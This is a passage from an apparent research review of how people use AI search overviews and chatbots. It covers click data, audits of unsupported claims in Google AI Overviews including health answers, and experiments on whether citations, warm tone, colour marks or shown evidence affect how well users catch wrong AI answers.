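Gholami and colleagues also found a brief rise in searching when people adopted a chatbot and a lasting rise in the number of websites they visited. Search Engine Journal describes additional data the team collected from 308 Chrome users in 2025. Sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine lasted longer and covered more websites than other sessions, while sessions with only a chatbot were shorter and covered fewer. Using both may take longer because people check one against the other, as in the student studies. People may also use both tools mainly for their hardest questions.

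Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests for which ChatGPT searched the web. The researchers' own records end 16 months earlier, so the balance between the two tools may have changed considerably since.

### What a missing click can show about effort

Agarwal and Sen's June figures suggest that counting every search without a click as effort saved would greatly exaggerate the saving. For every 100 searches where Google had an overview, people opened an outside website in 46 when the extension hid the overview and in 27 when it did not. The overview therefore removed the need, or at least the wish, to open a website in about 19 of the 73 searches where people opened none.

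In the other 54, people opened nothing even when there was no overview. Some had probably found what they wanted in a snippet. Others may have reworded the query, and someone who tries three queries before clicking has made two zero-click searches. An overview could still have helped these people by answering a question they would otherwise have abandoned, but that would not change the click count.

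Pew's figures for ended sessions have a similar problem, because Pew counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds or more. By that definition, Pew would count a session as over when someone copies an electricity price into a spreadsheet, even if they are still in the middle of the task.

Missing clicks are even harder to interpret for ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues found that people went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The ChatGPT figure includes sessions spent drafting emails or doing other work that needs no website. A session can also cover a whole conversation, which might replace several queries. The researchers could not see the prompts, so they could not separate searches from other uses.

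They also found that 74% of households using ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months, compared with 10% of households using Google. Most of this difference arises because the average household used ChatGPT much less, with about 7 sessions in the period compared with 211 Google queries. If each session had a 5.4% chance of leading to a followed link, a household with 7 sessions would have about a two-thirds chance of never following one.

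People followed links more often, at a rate of about 13%, in sessions surrounded by visits to academic or programming sites. These users may have been checking answers, but they may also have wanted a paper or a piece of code that ChatGPT could only point to.

Even in the 19 searches where an overview did replace a visit, the record does not show whether the person was better off. The skipped page might only have repeated the overview, or it might have corrected it. In the medical experiment by Bink and colleagues, people opened fewer results when the overview was false, so a lack of clicks is not a sign that an answer was right. Skipping the page saves the same effort in either case, but a person who misses a correction may lose much more later by acting on the mistake.

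## Audits of generated answers and experiments on checking them

How much people lose by skipping a page depends on how often answers are wrong and whether readers would notice. Researchers study how often answers are wrong through audits, comparing the claims in a large sample of answers with the pages those answers cite. To study whether readers would notice, they give people answers that contain known errors.

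### One claim in nine

In an early audit, Liu and others (2023) found many unsupported statements and inaccurate citations in the answers of popular AI search engines (cited in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). Those products have since changed so much that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. (Xu, Feng and Chen, who compared ChatGPT with Google in 2023, are a different team.)

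A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single claims. It divided compound sentences, replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone, and dropped headings and repeats. The same model then compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of 98,020 claims |
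|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
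| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. Nearly two thirds of these are omissions.

An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, even though none of the cited pages mentions it. Some claims that a cited page contradicted were probably right too. When an overview gave the current temperature, the weather page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather, counted as supported.

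The researchers also did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, the unsupported rate would fall to 5.3%.

Other weaknesses could have made the rate too low. Two people rechecked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98, and in both disagreements the model's label had been too generous. But they checked only 20 labels of each kind, so only 20 of the nearly 83,000 "clear" claims. If one in 20 of all the "clear" claims were unsupported, the overall rate would rise by about four percentage points. The model also missed about one fact in six when splitting the overviews, and those facts may have been better or worse supported than the rest.

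A supported claim can also be false, because the audit tested whether overviews matched their sources, not whether the sources were right. An overview that repeated the installer's pump efficiency of 4 and linked to the installer's page would pass, even if the householder's pump would only reach 2.5.

Unsupported claims tend to occur in the same overviews. The average overview contained 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, only about a quarter of overviews of that length would have none, but 42% of the audited overviews had none. Another 64 overviews had no supported claims at all. Readers can't tell whether an answer needs a little correction or a lot without checking it. Checking all 13 claims at 65 seconds each would take 14 minutes, far longer than the ranked search took in the earlier comparison.

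### Health answers in September 2026

A more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), produced a much worse result. It put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection with marking criteria written by doctors for each question. Google returned an overview for 96% of them.

The researchers used HallOumi, a program that checks whether a document supports a statement. It rated 47% of the cited statements it could score as supported. People rechecked 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those cases they thought the page did support the statement. After correcting for these disagreements, the researchers estimated that 57% of cited statements were supported (95% confidence interval: 45% to 69%). In one unsupported case, an overview included the advice to keep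 a child awake after a bump to the head. None of the cited pages gave that advice.

A further 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for questions where a poor answer could do serious harm (18%) than for low-risk questions (6%).

The audits differ even more on health claims than in their headline figures. Xu and colleagues found only about 5% of health claims unsupported, although they had just 74 health overviews. Harder questions may explain part of the gap, since HealthBench questions average 44 words and many describe a complicated case. But Agnoli and colleagues got similar results for the shorter questions alone, so differences in method probably explain more of it.

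Xu and colleagues split overviews into single facts, whereas Agnoli and colleagues judged longer statements, about seven per overview including headings. If a statement contains three facts and each has an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 30% of such statements will contain at least one unsupported fact. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages attached to it. A true claim with a misplaced link would therefore pass the first audit and fail the second. The first test is more useful to a reader deciding whether to believe the overview, while the second is closer to what a reader who clicks the link to check will experience.

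Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to mark the medical quality of the answers against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, and the doctors wrote their criteria for chatbot replies, which are slightly longer than overviews. In 2,065 cases the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made at least one such claim. When a question described a possible emergency, 95% of overviews recommended care with the right urgency.

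Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy or completeness. Overviews without citations scored about the same (40%) as those with them (39%). This may be because the model generated its answers mostly from its training data, or because Google's systems added links after the model had written the text, but Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which.

This weakens the case for checking an answer only through its own links. Following a link can reveal that a claim misstates its source, which is a good reason to doubt that claim. But even if every link checks out, the reader has learned little about whether the answer omits something a doctor would mention. Checking for omissions requires a source the reader found separately.

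### Mistakes that links do not expose

Audits that check claims one at a time also miss errors in how an answer combines its sources. Before their user study, Schott and colleagues looked for these errors in summaries of results from ten searches on their social science search engine. Three of the researchers compared each summary with the titles, abstracts and keywords of the five results it was meant to cover, and agreed on a verdict. They judged five of the ten GPT-4o mini summaries fully correct, and two of the ten from Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, and sorted the problems they found into six types.

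| Type of error | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Describes something the source does not contain | 3 | 3 |
| Guesses at a connection with the query | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves out one or more results | 2 | 0 |
| Gives a wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Groups unrelated studies together | 0 | 2 |
| Has language or formatting faults | 0 | 2 |

The counts are too small to rank the two models, which are now old, but the types of error are still useful. A reader who follows the link will quickly notice a wrong study number. An unsupported description takes longer to catch because the reader has to read through the abstract to find that the claim isn't there. In one case, the summary mentioned "marriage transfers" when the source mentioned only marriage.

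The guesses came partly from the researchers' own instructions. They had asked the model to relate each result to the query, and it sometimes invented a relationship, for example by adding that a study "may provide contextual insights". A company that gives its model a similar instruction could cause the same fault.

Missing results and bad groupings are the hardest errors to catch by following links. Every sentence in a summary can be true and properly cited even if the summary omits the one study that disagrees. Schott and colleagues' participants could compare the summary with the five results on the same page, but someone who reads only an integrated answer has no such list.

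The results list may not include the sources an AI Overview used, because Google chooses sources for overviews differently. Xu and colleagues found that 30% of the websites cited in an average overview did not appear on the first page of results. In the health audit, overviews cited only 44% of the top five results.

The two teams disagree about whether this makes the sources better or worse. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues gave the cited websites an average of 0.73 and the whole first page of results 0.61. But the first three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources (0.75 and 0.74), and many people read no further. Agnoli and colleagues rated individual health pages and found that the overviews' sources did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria. The overviews' sources also included more commercial health publishers and fewer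 hospitals and government services. For users who would have read only the top few results, overviews therefore seem to improve the credibility of sources little, if at all.

### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan and colleagues tested whether people check doubtful chatbot answers and leave the rest unchecked. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

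Most of the 199 people either opened ordinary web pages on all six questions (82) or never opened any (63), while the other 54 opened them on only some questions. People were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open one.

People who checked the chatbot's answers almost never used its links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Instead, they ran new searches, which protects well against misplaced citations but repeats the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

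Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate, though the researchers' choice of questions may explain this. They picked questions with confusing search results and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's error, so someone who searched the web was likely to find the same mistake. For example, one question was which global investment firm had committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but there were many pages about similar investments. A search should help more with ordinary questions.

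People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, including when it was right. However, they rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have been explaining a choice they had already made.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants got a neutral version, and the others got the same content in a warm style, with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with it. The warm style had no reliable effect on whether they checked other sources.

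Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The result for wrong answers fits this conclusion, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and just missed statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. It also did not reliably reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because some people who rejected the chatbot's answer picked another wrong option from the remaining three.

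### Links as evidence and as decoration

A citation can make an answer easier to check, especially if the link opens the page at the relevant passage, as some of Google's do. But readers may take the mere presence of links as a sign that the answer is reliable and see no need to check it.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence of both effects. In August 2024, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination.

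| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.9 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.1 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 1.4 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 1.4 |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. An AI Overview resembles the last row, which combines an explanation with links. Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by only six percentage points, and people spent about 23 seconds longer on those questions.

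(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help.)

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked on all four occasions when links were available, which also suggests that checking is largely a personal habit. The click rate was 26% in the online experiment but about 64% in an earlier study where 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher, possibly because people check more when someone is watching.

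When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The researchers found the links for wrong answers by asking Perplexity to justify those answers, so the pages may not have clearly contradicted them, although the researchers judged most of the pages accurate.

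Links also raised people's confidence in wrong answers. For wrong answers without an explanation, confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had no links. But AI Overviews on health were about as good without citations as with them, so a lack of links would be a poor reason to reject one.

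### Marking doubtful numbers

If people rarely decide to check answers, an interface could show them where to look. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 120 people to make three car comparisons using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw answers in plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw the same red coloring but no green.

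On the third comparison, the first reply tended to contain an error. Only 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 58% of those shown red and green and 53% of those shown red alone. The improvement came from extra queries, which took more time. Most people without colours decided after one query, while most people with colours made two or more.

The colours also made people check more selectively. Among those who saw colours and began by asking the whole question, 5 of 24 followed up on the second comparison, where the answer was right, and 15 of 31 followed up on the third, where it was wrong. In the group without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up on either. About half the people who saw a red number still did not ask again.

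The benefit might be much smaller outside the laboratory. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure. The red marks also coincided with the error. A real model can be confident in a wrong number, which would then appear in green, and it may repeat the mistake when asked again. The participants also never looked at another source, so strictly speaking they were not verifying the answers.

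Average ratings of the tool were slightly lower with the colour marks, but the difference was not significant. Participants who saw the marks were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, perhaps because the marks made them want evidence.

### Showing the evidence

A tool could show readers the source text instead of marking doubtful claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this with showing a written explanation. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims, using Wikipedia articles, to fool readers. One group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim, and another saw an explanation GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs.

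People who read paragraphs were right 73% of the time and people who read explanations 74%, compared with 59% for people who saw neither. Explanation readers were faster, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for paragraph readers. When the explanation was right, its readers did better than the paragraph readers (87% compared with 79%). When it was wrong, they did much worse (35% compared with 54%), and worse than people with no help (49%).

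These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a model must be before reading its explanation beats reading the sources. If the model is right with probability p, the two methods are equally accurate when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.70. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, just above that level. If a newer model were right 95% of the time and people behaved in the same way, explanation readers would be right about 84% of the time and paragraph readers about 78%, and the explanations would still be faster. A better model could therefore make unchecked reading the better choice on average, while people remained just as helpless against the errors that were left.

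Si and colleagues also tried two designs meant to reduce that helplessness. In one, people saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim side by side. In the other, they saw the explanation with citations as well as the ten paragraphs. Both designs reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than the paragraphs alone. A drawback of arguing both sides is that the model must invent a case for the wrong one. For example, it argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune by saying that proposals for future missions meant there had been more than one.

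Showing where real sources disagree, as with the installer's 4 and the owner's 2.5, would be more useful. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who noticed that three of their twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it did not. Even with the contradiction, 70% agreed with the wrong answer, so disagreements probably have to be pointed out to readers.

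A quotation from the source makes an answer quicker to check only if readers compare it with the page. If they don't, it just gives them another reason to believe the answer. Si and colleagues report that people often found an explanation convincing because it quoted the source, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

Evidence may be safer to rely on when the model did not select it. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people nine answers each, some true, some slightly false and some badly false. One slightly false answer correctly said that swallowed chewing gum passes through the body, but added that it often blocks the intestines. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves.

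| Average rating out of 5 | Answer only | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy of slightly false answers | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy of badly false answers | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Overall opinion of the AI | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Showing people search results worked about as well against false answers as making them search, and took much less effort. Searching had the advantage of also making people rate true answers as more accurate. Neither method was enough for subtle errors. People still rated slightly false answers above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer.

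People also thought less of the AI when they had search results to compare it with. Nahar and colleagues suggest this was because people noticed its mistakes, and perhaps also because they had more to read. A company that judges its search tool by user ratings may therefore have a reason to leave out the evidence that helps people catch its errors.
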